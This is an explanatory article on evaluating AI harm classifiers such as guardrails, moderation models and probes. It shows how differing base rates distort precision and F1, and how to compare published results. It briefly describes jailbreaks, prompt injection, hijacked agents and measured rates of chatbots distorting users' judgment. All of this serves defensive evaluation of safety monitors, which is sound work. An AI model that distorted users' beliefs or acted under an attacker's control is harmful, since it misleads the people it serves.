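# Comparing safety classifiers for rare harmful outputs when their base rates differ

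## Harm classifiers, rare outputs and the base rate

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Chatbot companies run these classifiers on users' messages and the chatbot's answers so that they can block dangerous exchanges or send them to a human reviewer. Harm classifiers include guardrails, which sit between a user and a language model and block whatever they flag; moderation models, which sort content under a usage policy; and activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes the text.

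Teams build harm classifiers from different training data, often with different definitions of harm. The choice between two classifiers usually rests on recall, the share of harmful texts that a classifier caught, and precision, the share of its flags that were correct. Suppose both have a recall of 68%, but one has a precision of 94% and the other 47%. The first may be much better, but these numbers do not establish that, because precision depends on how common harm was in the test data as well as on the classifier. The same classifier can have a precision of 94% on one test set and 47% on another.

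### Four counts and the rates built on them

Evaluators start with a set of texts, each labeled "harmful" (a positive) or "harmless" (a negative). The share of positives in the set is its base rate, which many papers call the prevalence or the class prior. The classifier scores every text and flags those that score at or above a threshold the evaluators pick. Comparing the flags with the labels sorts the texts into four groups, which the table shows for an invented test of 10,000 chatbot outputs with a base rate of 1%.

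| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (positives) | 68 true positives | 32 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless (negatives) | 396 false positives | 9,504 true negatives | 9,900 |
| Total | 464 | 9,536 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the classifier flags, here 68 of 100 (68%). The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 396 of 9,900 (4%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive, here 68 of 464 (14.7%).

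Recall uses only the row of harmful outputs, and the false-positive rate uses only the row of harmless ones. Precision uses the column of flagged outputs, which includes both kinds, so it depends on the proportion of each that the evaluators happened to collect. If they added another 9,900 harmless outputs of the same kind, the classifier would flag about 396 more. Recall would still be 68% and the false-positive rate 4%, but precision would fall to 68 of 860, or 7.9%.

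All of these rates are measured at a single threshold. Lowering it flags more texts of both classes, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together, and precision usually drops. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Model validation in machine learning*). A classifier that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every positive above every negative has an AUROC of 1.

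The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Its usual summary is average precision, which goes through the thresholds from strict to lenient and adds up

(gain in recall at this threshold) × (precision at this threshold).

Average precision is close to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and many papers use the two names interchangeably. Random scores give an average precision about equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.01 on the set in the table.

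### Precision as a function of the base rate

The dependence on the base rate has an exact form. Write b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, and take a set of n texts. It contains bn positives, of which the classifier flags a share R, so there are bRn correct flags. It also contains (1 − b)n negatives, of which the classifier flags a share F, so there are (1 − b)Fn wrong ones. Precision is correct flags over all flags, and n cancels:

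precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.0068 / (0.0068 + 0.0396), or 14.7% again. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same relation using the ratio of positives to negatives in place of b. Williams also notes that precision goes to 1 as the base rate goes to 1, and to 0 as the base rate goes to 0 unless the false-positive rate is exactly zero.

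For work by hand a second version is easier. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones, instead of by all flags, gives the odds that a flag is correct:

odds of a correct flag = b/(1 − b) × R/F

The factor b/(1 − b) describes the set of texts, and R/F describes the classifier at its threshold. In the table, the odds are 1/99 × 17, or 17 correct flags for every 99 wrong ones. Precision is therefore 17/(17 + 99), which is again 14.7%.

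At any given base rate, the classifier with the larger R/F has the higher precision. For at least half of a classifier's flags to be correct, its R/F must be at least (1 − b)/b, which is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at a base rate of 0.1%.

The figures of 94% and 47% come from a worked example that Baygin and colleagues built so that readers could check it by hand. It has two test sets, each with 100 positives. One has 100 negatives and the other has 1,900, so the base rates are 50% and 5%. Within each class, scores are distributed across ten bins in the same way in both sets, and the classifier flags everything in the top three bins. In both sets it catches 68 positives and flags 4% of the negatives, which gives 4 false positives in the first set and 76 in the second. Precision is therefore 68 of 72, or 94.4%, at a base rate of 50%, and 68 of 144, or 47.2%, at 5%.

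The two ROC curves are identical, with an AUROC of 0.934 in both sets, but average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 79.1% to 55.7%. Although 0.463 is the lower average precision, it is about nine times its floor of 0.05, whereas 0.918 is less than twice its floor of 0.5, so a reader cannot interpret average precision without knowing the base rate.

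The invented test of 10,000 outputs used the same recall and false-positive rate, so it extends the example to a third base rate, and the formula carries it further down:

| Base rate | b/(1 − b) | Odds of a correct flag (R/F = 17) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 94.4% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 17 to 19 | 47.2% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 17 to 99 | 14.7% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 17 to 999 | 1.7% |
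| 0.05% | 1 to 1,999 | 17 to 1,999 | 0.8% |

At the bottom of the table, precision is almost proportional to the base rate, so halving the base rate roughly halves precision. At the top, precision levels off near 100%, and even a large change in the base rate changes it by only a few percentage points.

Even a much stronger classifier loses precision as the base rate falls. A hypothetical classifier with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1% (R/F = 75) has a precision of 89.3% at a base rate of 10% and 7.0% at a base rate of 0.1%.

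### What the formula takes for granted

The formula converts a result from one base rate to another only if R and F stay the same when b changes. For this, the classifier's scores for harmful texts must have the same distribution in the new set as in the old one, and so must its scores for harmless texts. Only the proportion of harmful to harmless texts may differ. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) state this condition in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* before they apply the formula. Their classifiers check the records of AI agents (language models that act by calling tools such as e-mail or payment services) for signs of an attacker's control.

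When the condition holds, the formula works well. Williams trained a simple classifier on artificial data and drew its precision-recall curve on a test set with 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then rescaled that curve with the formula to predict the curve for a set with only 500 positives. The prediction closely matched the curve measured on such a set. This is the easiest case for the formula, because both test sets came from the same generator.

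*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) put the formula to a harder test on real data, using one detector on three pools with base rates of 100%, 82% and 10.5%. Precision was 1.000, 0.910 and 0.183 respectively. Averaging the first two values, as if precision were a fixed property of the detector, gives an estimate of 0.955 for the third pool, which is more than five times too high. The formula gave 0.177, which is about 3% too low. That calculation used the recall measured in the third pool itself, so the result supports carrying over only the false-positive rate.

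The condition can also fail while the base rate stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues report that a classifier with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one, when 2% of an agent's sessions were under attack. When they varied the share of hard negatives (harmless sessions that resemble attacks) and kept the base rate at 2%, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. Recall stayed the same because the positives had not changed, so the odds form implies that the false-positive rate changed by a factor of more than three. A false-positive rate depends on the collection of harmless texts used to measure it, and the formula cannot correct for a change in that collection.

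### How rare harm is in real use

The most direct figures come from companies' measurements of their own traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% indicate potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% indicate possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users' distress and attachment, most of which the model did not cause. Harmful replies in such conversations should be rarer still, as long as the model handles a good share of the conversations properly.

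A classifier that judges whole accounts works at a different base rate from one that judges single messages, even on the same traffic. Among users active in a given week, 0.15% show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The second figure is seven times the share of messages with such signs.

Anthropic published a comparable count in January 2026, from 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. It measured "disempowerment", in which an AI shapes a user's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that the user's own judgment is fundamentally compromised. The potential for severe disempowerment appeared in between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. The Decoder, a news site, breaks this down into about 1 in 1,300 conversations for a distorted picture of reality, 1 in 2,100 for distorted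 value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Milder forms were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The underlying paper, *Who's in Charge?*, reports substantially higher rates in personal domains such as relationships and lifestyle. Within this one study, the base rate varies about a hundredfold depending on which types and severities of harm are counted, so two teams that define the harm differently will face different base rates on identical traffic.

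All of these figures are estimates, and rare events are hard to count. OpenAI warns that its numbers may change materially as its methods mature, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on them. For example, if the true rate is 0.05%, a classifier with perfect recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will flag about 0.15% of messages. Counting every flagged message as harmful would overstate the rate of harm threefold. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

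Counting in live traffic is also impossible before a model is released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the rate of bad replies in advance. The researchers take de-identified conversations from an earlier deployment, keep the opening part of each and have the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is their estimate of the rate after release. OpenAI, where the work took place, describes an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations that tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour. Because this method counts the model's own outputs, it comes closer than a count of sensitive messages to the base rate relevant to a classifier of harmful outputs.

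### How common harm is in test sets

Test sets contain a much larger share of positives than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of classifiers for hijacked or misbehaving agents. Where a test set mixed both classes, positives made up between 16% and 86% of it, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. For prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a language model reads, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives counts of harmless and injected texts in several evaluation sets, which imply base rates of about 28%, 42% and 67%. The paper also notes that when a system screens every tool output, harmless outputs are far more common than injected ones. No first-hand figure for attacks on agents is as reliable as OpenAI's or Anthropic's counts. Abbasi and colleagues call the share of successful hijacks in real sessions small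 and unknown, and use 1% to 10% in their calculations.

At a base rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 messages contains about five positives, which is too few to estimate recall. Evaluators therefore gather positives on purpose, and often pick difficult ones. For example, OpenAI built the benchmarks in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it notes that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Enriched sets work well for measuring recall, and they can also be used to measure the false-positive rate if the harmless examples are realistic. However, precision measured on an enriched set reflects a much higher base rate of harm than real traffic has.

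Precision can look high when most of the test prompts are harmful. In a medical example, *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested two classifiers on 464 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a base rate of 82%. The classifier built on Claude Sonnet missed 0.86% of the harmful prompts and flagged 16% of the harmless ones. The one built on GPT-4.1-mini missed 5.4% and flagged 45%. These rates give a precision of about 97% and 91% on the test set, where flagging every prompt would have given 82%. The second classifier's precision is high even though it flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts, because there were so few of them.

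Base rates differ enough between test sets that two teams can report different precision for equally good classifiers, even if both follow common practice. If the classifier with 68% recall and a 4% false-positive rate kept those rates on both the 28% and the 67% prompt-injection sets, its precision would be about 87% on the first and 97% on the second. If two teams published those figures for separately trained classifiers with the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifiers would seem to differ in quality, but the ten-point gap would come entirely from the base rates.

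## Testing both classifiers on the same data

Base rates are especially likely to differ in comparisons of training data, because a team that builds a new training set often builds a test set to go with it. The difference can arise in four ways, each of which can be spotted in the results table.

### How unequal base rates enter a comparison

When each team tests its classifier on a held-out part of its own data, the test set has about the same base rate as the training data. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a Polish-language guardrail on separate parts of one collection, in which 45% of the texts were harmful. Another team's collection might be only 10% harmful. Readers can spot this problem in a results table if each classifier has a different test set, with different counts of positives and negatives, sometimes under a shared heading such as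 "held-out F1".

Teams may also test classifiers on the same texts but label those texts under different definitions of harm, so the number of positives differs between classifiers. Wróbel and colleagues ran several guardrails on 3,000 randomly chosen user prompts, and annotators judged the flagged prompts separately under each guardrail's own definition. The smaller version of Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.65% and the larger version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 had 13.62%, but the two figures don't share a base rate. Nobody can calculate the separate base rates, because the annotators saw only prompts that at least one guardrail had flagged.

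A third way is through the threshold. Many classifiers have a default threshold, often 0.5, and a classifier trained mostly on harmful texts tends to give higher scores than one trained mostly on harmless texts. At the same threshold, it therefore tends to have both higher recall and a higher false-positive rate on the same test set, but lowering the threshold for any other reason has the same effect. When Wróbel and colleagues corrected the crime threshold of their smaller model, its precision on user prompts rose from 67% to 78%, and its recall on a set of mostly crime-related prompts fell from 70% to 56%.

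Finally, evaluators may enrich a test set by searching for positives with keywords or an existing classifier. A nearly even split between the classes is a sign of this, as is a mention of filtering in the data description. This can also inflate recall, because the search finds only the kinds of harm that the keywords or the older classifier can detect. The 45% collection behind Bielik Guard came from such a search. Among the 3,000 unfiltered prompts, the smaller model flagged 85, and annotators confirmed 66 of them as harmful, or 2.2% of the total. The true share is higher if the model missed any harmful prompts.

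### A grid of classifiers and test sets

Evaluators should score every classifier on every test set and report the results in a grid, with one row per classifier and one column per test set. Each cell should give the base rate, the numbers of positives and negatives, how many of each the classifier flagged, and its recall and false-positive rate. Readers can use these counts to compute any other metric at the threshold used and to calculate what precision would be at another base rate.

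Within a column, all classifiers are tested on the same texts with the same labels, so the base rate cannot cause a difference between them. One of them may still have an advantage, for example because its training labels followed the same definition of harm as the test labels. If the evaluators used one classifier's flags to find the positives, that classifier has an unfair advantage in recall.

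Within a row, the classifier and its threshold stay the same while the data change. A different base rate alone would not change recall or the false-positive rate, apart from chance. A change in recall beyond chance therefore means that the positives differ in kind or in labeling between datasets, and a change in the false-positive rate means the same for the negatives.

The diagonal of the grid contains each classifier's result on the test set that matches its training data. Separate papers often report only these cells, which are the worst ones to compare because the classifier, texts, labels and base rate all differ between them. The off-diagonal cells show how much of its performance a classifier keeps on the other team's data. When neither team's test set resembles the intended use, the grid needs another column for results on a labeled sample from that use.

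### The ARBITER grid

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, report enough figures to fill in such a grid. Their guardrail, ARBITER, writes the strongest harmless and strongest harmful readings of a prompt, compares them and labels the prompt. The researchers trained it separately on three datasets, with the same base model and settings each time. AEGIS 2.0 covers 12 core and 9 finer categories of harm. WildGuardMix consists largely of synthetic prompts, including jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. ToxicChat contains real prompts that users sent to a public chatbot demo.

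Precision, recall and the false-positive rate together imply test-set base rates of about 54% for AEGIS 2.0, 44% for WildGuardMix and 7% for ToxicChat. The paper does not state these base rates. Each cell below gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Trained on | AEGIS 2.0 test (54%) | WildGuardMix test (44%) | ToxicChat test (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 86.0% / 13.5% | 84.5% / 12.3% | 77.9% / 3.0% |
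| WildGuardMix | 92.2% / 38.5% | 86.3% / 6.2% | 87.9% / 5.2% |
| ToxicChat | 73.9% / 12.6% | 63.7% / 6.7% | 90.3% / 2.3% |

The next table gives precision at the test set's own base rate, then at a base rate of 1%, calculated from the same two rates.

| Trained on | AEGIS 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 88.2% → 6.1% | 84.3% → 6.5% | 66.6% → 20.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 73.7% → 2.4% | 91.6% → 12.4% | 56.5% → 14.6% |
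| ToxicChat | 87.3% → 5.6% | 88.1% → 8.8% | 75.3% → 28.7% |

The conversion does not change the order of precision within any column, because it leaves each version's ratio of recall to false-positive rate unchanged. On WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, the version trained on matching data has both the highest recall and the lowest false-positive rate. On AEGIS 2.0, the versions trained on AEGIS 2.0 and on ToxicChat differ by less than one point in precision. That difference is too small to rank them, since the published rates appear to come from a single training run. Over three runs, the standard deviation of F1 was between 0.1 and 1.1 points, depending on the cell.

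The precision ranking along the diagonal changes with the base rate. At the original base rates, the ToxicChat version has the lowest precision on its home test set, 75.3%, compared with 88.2% and 91.6% for the other two on theirs. At a base rate of 1%, it has the highest, 28.7% compared with 6.1% and 12.4%.

When each version is tested on its own test set, much of the ToxicChat version's lead comes from an easier test set, so the lead doesn't show that ToxicChat is the best training set. All three versions have their lowest false-positive rate on the ToxicChat test, and the version trained on AEGIS 2.0 goes from 6.1% on its own test set to 20.8% on ToxicChat. Only testing all three on the same data removes the ToxicChat version's advantage.

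The version trained on WildGuardMix has the largest jump, flagging 6.2% of the harmless prompts in its own test set but 38.5% of those in AEGIS 2.0. The threshold is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the jump on its own. Either the harmless AEGIS prompts are harder, or many of them count as harmful under the definition the version learned from WildGuardMix. Someone would have to read the flagged prompts to tell which, because recall and the false-positive rate don't show why a prompt was flagged.

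Within a column, changing the base rate doesn't change which version has the higher precision, but it may change which has the higher F1. On the WildGuardMix test, the version trained on AEGIS 2.0 has an F1 of 84.4% and the one trained on ToxicChat has 73.9%. At a base rate of 1%, the same true and false positive rates give F1 scores of 12.1% and 15.4%, so the order reverses. The ToxicChat version misses many more positives, which greatly affects F1 when 44% of the prompts are harmful. It also raises about half as many false alarms, which matters more when 99% are harmless. A claim based on F1 that one training set transfers better than another may therefore hold only near the test set's base rate.

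Test sets with the same name can contain different data. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced WildGuardMix, also reports results on ToxicChat, but its version has 362 harmful and 2,491 harmless prompts, a base rate of 12.7% instead of about 7%. That version includes only prompts labeled by people, which probably accounts for the difference. If the ARBITER version trained on WildGuardMix kept its recall and false-positive rate on that set, its F1 would be about 79% instead of 69%.

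### Removing one data source at a time

Another way to compare training data is an ablation, which involves retraining a classifier without one of its sources and scoring both versions on the same test set. Since the test set is the same, its base rate cannot explain a gap between their scores. However, removing a source also makes the training set smaller and may change the training mix.

Rao and colleagues did this with WildGuard, a guardrail trained on synthetic requests, synthetic jailbreaks, prompts written by annotators and a small sample from real chat logs. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) removed the synthetic data from the training set of Roblox Guard 1.0, which the gaming company Roblox built to work with different sets of safety rules. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed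 three sources in turn from the training data of a guardrail for finance, medicine and law.

| Classifier | Source removed | Share of training examples | Positives before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Real chat logs | 2% | 51% → 51% | 70.8% → 60.5% on ToxicChat |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Synthetic data | 45% | 56% → 47% | 79.6% → 20.3% on Roblox's test set |
| ExpGuard | Specialist prompts | 35% | 53% → 52% | 93.3% → 85.3% on ExpGuard's test set |
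| ExpGuard | Real chat logs | 16% | 53% → 56% | 85.7% → 84.1%, average of six public sets |
| ExpGuard | Human-written data | 49% | 53% → 49% | 85.7% → 81.3%, average of six public sets |

WildGuard's share of positives covers prompts without a reply, and ExpGuard's covers the whole dataset, of which the test set is 4%. ExpGuard's F1 scores are for prompts.

WildGuard's result is the cleanest of these because removing the chat logs barely changed the size or mix of the training set. They supplied only 944 harmful and 944 harmless prompts out of 86,759 training examples. Without them, F1 on ToxicChat still fell by 10.3 points. ToxicChat also consists of real user prompts, so F1 probably fell because the chat logs contained a kind of text that the other sources lacked. On WildGuard's own test set, F1 for prompts fell by only 0.2 points, so a team that looked only at its own test set would have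 concluded that the chat logs barely helped.

The much larger fall for Roblox Guard has several possible causes. The synthetic data made up almost half of the training set and contained a higher share of positives than the rest. It was also the only training data generated from Roblox's own policy, which the test set follows and which includes categories such as directing users to other platforms. To isolate the value of the source, a team could randomly remove as many positives and negatives from the full training set as the synthetic data contained, then compare a model trained on what remains with the one trained without synthetic data.

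ExpGuard's averaged results could hide a large loss on one test set. Removing the chat logs lowered its average over six public test sets by 1.6 points. In WildGuard's equivalent ablation, the average over five public sets fell by only 2.2 points, although the score on ToxicChat fell by 10.3. If ExpGuard's loss was all on one set, that set's score fell by 9.6 points. The averages in ExpGuard's ablation can't show whether this happened, but separate scores for each test set would.

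### What F1 leaves out

The drop in WildGuard's F1 does not reveal which kind of error increased. Suppose the full version had a recall of 80% on ToxicChat. Its F1 of 70.8% then implies a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Two quite different changes would lower F1 to 60.5%:

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version (assumed recall) | 80% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
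| More false alarms | 80% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| More missed positives | 63% | 6.7% | 0.9% |

In the first case, a team that reviews flagged messages would face almost twice as many false alarms and catch as many harmful messages as before. In the second, its workload would hardly change, but it would miss 37% of the harmful messages instead of 20%. A shift in the threshold could also explain some of the drop, and one F1 score per version is not enough to distinguish that from poorer ranking.

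Very low F1 scores are more informative about recall. In Roblox's test set, 892 of the 2,872 examples are harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 47%. The version without synthetic data scored 20.3%. Its recall must therefore be between 11%, if it flagged no harmless examples, and 36%, if it flagged all of them. The full version's F1 of 79.6% requires a recall of at least 66%, so removing the synthetic data lowered recall by at least 30 points on this test.

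F1 doesn't measure false alarms when a test set has no harmless examples. Two of the five public prompt sets in Rao and colleagues' average contain only harmful prompts: SimpleSafetyTests, with 100, and HarmBench, with 239. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100% on both. Precision is always 100% on these sets, so F1 depends only on recall and, when recall is high, falls more slowly than recall does. When the researchers removed the synthetic jailbreaks from WildGuard's training data, F1 on HarmBench fell from 98.9% to 86.7%, which means recall fell from about 98% to 77%.

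The F1 score for flagging everything is a useful reference point on any test set. It equals 2b/(1 + b), where b is the base rate. For the three ARBITER test sets, this is about 70% on AEGIS 2.0, 61% on WildGuardMix and 13% on ToxicChat. An F1 of 82% on AEGIS 2.0 is therefore only 12 points above the score for flagging everything, while an F1 of 69% on ToxicChat is 56 points above it.

### A precision of 97% from a constant answer

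In an extreme example from the Bielik Guard paper, Wróbel and colleagues tested four versions of their guardrail on Gadzi Jezyk, a set of 520 toxic Polish prompts, 505 of them (97.1%) related to crime. Precision was between 0.973 and 0.985. The guardrail gives a separate yes or no for each of five categories (hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm), so a reader has to find out what was counted before comparing these figures with any others.

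The paper does not say which decisions its precision figures cover, but its other figures indicate that the researchers pooled all five categories. Pooling gives 2,600 yes-or-no decisions, of which 601 should be yes, a base rate of 23%. If precision referred to a simple choice between harmful and harmless, it would be exactly 1, because all 520 prompts are toxic. If it referred to the crime category alone, specificity (the share of negatives left unflagged) could be 14/15, or 0.933, or 1, but not the reported 0.994 to 0.998, because only 15 prompts are unrelated to crime.

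On this count, a rule that answered yes to everything would have a precision of 0.23. But a rule that marked every prompt as crime and nothing else would be right for 505 of the 520 prompts, a precision of 0.971, and would find 505 of the 601 positives, a recall of 0.84.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four versions of Bielik Guard | 0.973–0.985 | 0.557–0.762 | 0.712–0.855 |
| "Crime" for every prompt | 0.971 | 0.840 | 0.901 |

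Marking every prompt as crime gives a precision within 0.2 to 1.4 points of the guardrail's, and a higher recall and F1 than any of its four versions. The guardrail does much better than this on ordinary messages, where marking everything as crime would be useless. The 3,000 user prompts are the better guide to its precision. On those prompts, the version that scored 0.985 on the crime-heavy set had a precision of 77.65%.

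## Bringing two results to the same base rate

Evaluators cannot always run two classifiers on the same texts. One team may keep its test set private, or a company may publish results for a classifier that outsiders have no access to. The comparison then has to start from published figures for two test sets with different base rates. It takes three steps:

1. Recover each classifier's false-positive rate from its published precision, recall and base rate.
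2. Choose one reference base rate.
3. Recompute precision for both classifiers at that rate, leaving recall and the false-positive rate unchanged.

This removes the effect of the base rates and nothing else. If one team tested on easier harmless texts, its classifier keeps that advantage.

### Recovering the false-positive rate

Many papers report precision and recall but leave out the false-positive rate. Rearranging the precision formula, with P for precision, gives it:

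F = b/(1 − b) × R × (1 − P)/P

Suppose classifier A has a recall of 80% and a precision of 87.3% on a test set that is 30% harmful. Its false-positive rate is 0.3/0.7 × 0.8 × 0.127/0.873, or 5%. At a base rate of 3%, the same recall and false-positive rate give a precision of 0.024/(0.024 + 0.0485), or 33%.

Converting precision alone to another base rate doesn't require recall. The odds that a flag is correct are proportional to b/(1 − b), which falls by a factor of 13.9 when the base rate drops from 30% to 3%. A's odds therefore fall from 6.86 to 0.49, which gives a precision of 0.49/1.49, again 33%. Recall is still needed to calculate F1 and to judge whether two precision figures come from similarly strict thresholds.

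*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example that is useful for checking a spreadsheet that does these conversions. In it, a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% has a precision of 88.9% at a base rate of 50% and 0.8% at a base rate of 0.1%.

Other published figures also lead to the false-positive rate:

| Published figures | How to get F |
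|---|---|
| Specificity | F = 1 − specificity |
| F1, recall and base rate | P = F1 × R/(2R − F1), then the formula above |
| Accuracy, recall and base rate | F = 1 − (accuracy − bR)/(1 − b) |

Some papers report too little for any of these methods. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) reports that for 823 of 2,456 published results, about a third, the papers gave too little information to rebuild the table of true and false positives and negatives.

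The figures must all come from one test set and one threshold, with harmful texts as the positive class. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, the same four counts give an F1 of 0.727 when one class is treated as positive and 0.984 when the other is. The formula also doesn't work for a "macro" score, which averages the scores for the harmful and harmless classes, or for an average over several datasets.

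### Rounding when precision is close to 100%

The recovered false-positive rate becomes unreliable when precision is close to 100%. The table assumes 80% recall, a 50% base rate and a published precision rounded to the nearest whole percent.

| Published precision | Precision before rounding | False-positive rate | Precision at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.5–80.5% | 19.4–20.6% | 3.8–4.0% |
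| 95% | 94.5–95.5% | 3.8–4.7% | 14.8–17.7% |
| 99% | 98.5–99.5% | 0.4–1.2% | 39.9–66.8% |
| 100% | 99.5–100% | 0–0.4% | 66.8–100% |

The false-positive rate F depends on 1 − P, the share of flags that are wrong. If a paper reports a precision P of 99%, rounded to the nearest percent, that share could be between 0.5% and 1.5%, so F is uncertain by a factor of three. Test sets with a high share of harmful texts produce these high precision figures, and their results most need converting.

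Baygin and colleagues treat each published value as a range extending half a unit in the last decimal place on either side. Converting both ends of the range shows how much rounding affects the result. According to *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023), the margin grows to a whole unit if a paper may have cut off the extra digits or always rounded up.

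The numbers of positives and negatives can narrow the range a great deal, because flags come in whole numbers. Suppose a test set has 100 of each, and a classifier has a recall of 80% and a precision of 99%. It must have made 80 correct flags and one wrong one, since no wrong flags would give a precision of 100% and two would give 98%. Its false-positive rate on the test was therefore 1%, which implies a precision of 45% at a base rate of 1%. Rounding is no longer a problem, but the estimate depends on a single false positive, and by chance there could easily have been none or two.

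### When the gap vanishes, reverses or survives

Suppose another team reports that its classifier, B, also has a recall of 80%, on a test set that is only 3% harmful. The table gives three precision figures the team might have published, all far below A's 87%.

| B's published precision | B's false-positive rate | Both at 3% | Both at 30% | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5% | A 33%, B 33% | A 87%, B 87% | vanishes |
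| 55% | 2% | A 33%, B 55% | A 87%, B 94% | reverses |
| 20% | 10% | A 33%, B 20% | A 87%, B 77% | survives |

If B's published precision is 33%, B is exactly as good as A, and the 54-point gap between their published precisions comes entirely from the difference in base rates. If it is 55%, B is the better classifier, because it raises fewer than half as many false alarms on the same harmless texts. If it is 20%, A is better, but its lead shrinks from 67 points in the published figures to 13 when both are compared at a base rate of 3%.

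A quick way to reach the same verdicts is to convert A's precision to B's base rate and compare it with B's published precision. Here A's converted precision is 33%, so B is better if its published precision is higher. Converting only one result also reduces rounding error.

Comparing odds separates the part of a published gap due to base rates from the part due to the classifiers. When B's precision is 20%, A's published odds of a correct flag are 27.7 times B's. The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of 13.9, and A's higher R/F (16 against B's 8) accounts for the remaining factor of 2. When B's precision is 55%, A's odds are 5.5 times B's. The base rates still contribute a factor of 13.9, but A's R/F is only 0.4 times B's, so B is the better classifier by that measure.

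All three cases assume equal recall. If B had a recall of 40%, a higher converted precision might only mean that its team had picked a stricter threshold.

### The order of precision and the order of F1

The classifier with the larger R/F has the higher precision at any reference base rate, but the size of the gap depends on the rate chosen. Medical researchers call R/F the positive likelihood ratio and often use it to calculate precision at several base rates. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot* (2019) covers blood tests for glanders, a disease of horses, in a sample in which 7.9% of the animals were infected. Among the four most promising tests, the weakest had an R/F of 26.9 and the strongest 216.9. At a base rate of 3%, their precision is 45.4% and 87.0%, so the strongest test's precision is about twice the weakest's. At 0.1%, it is 2.6%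 and 17.8%, almost a sevenfold difference.

F1 behaves differently because it also includes recall, which doesn't change with the base rate. In terms of the base rate,

F1 = 2R / (R + 1 + F × (1 − b)/b)

The next table compares a lenient classifier, C, with a strict one, D.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 50% | F1 at 1% | Precision at 50% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
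| C | 95% | 5% | 95% | 28% | 95% | 16% |
| D | 70% | 0.5% | 82% | 64% | 99% | 59% |

D has the higher precision at both base rates, but C has the higher F1 at 50% and D has the higher F1 at 1%. As in the ARBITER grid, this is because F1 depends mostly on missed harm when harm is common and on false alarms when it is rare. At a 1% base rate, C raises 495 false alarms for every 100 harmful texts, while D raises about 50. The two F1 scores are equal at a base rate of about 10.8%.

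An F1 score converted to a reference base rate should be reported with that rate. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, warn that researchers could pick the base rate at which their own classifier scores best. They recommend plotting each classifier's F1 against the base rate, so that readers can see at which base rates the ranking changes.

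### Choosing the reference base rate

The natural choice is the share of harmful texts in the stream that the classifier will screen, counted per message or per account to match what it scores. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, suggest different rates for different purposes:

| Purpose | Reference base rate |
|---|---|
| Comparing performance across groups, such as users of different languages | The average over the groups |
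| Tracking a classifier over time | The average in past data |
| A performance guarantee to a customer | A rate that both sides agree on beforehand |
| Forecasting performance before release | The lowest rate that seems plausible |

Precision calculated at the lowest plausible base rate is the worst the team should expect. Using an agreed base rate prevents a surge or drop in attacks from looking like a change in the classifier.

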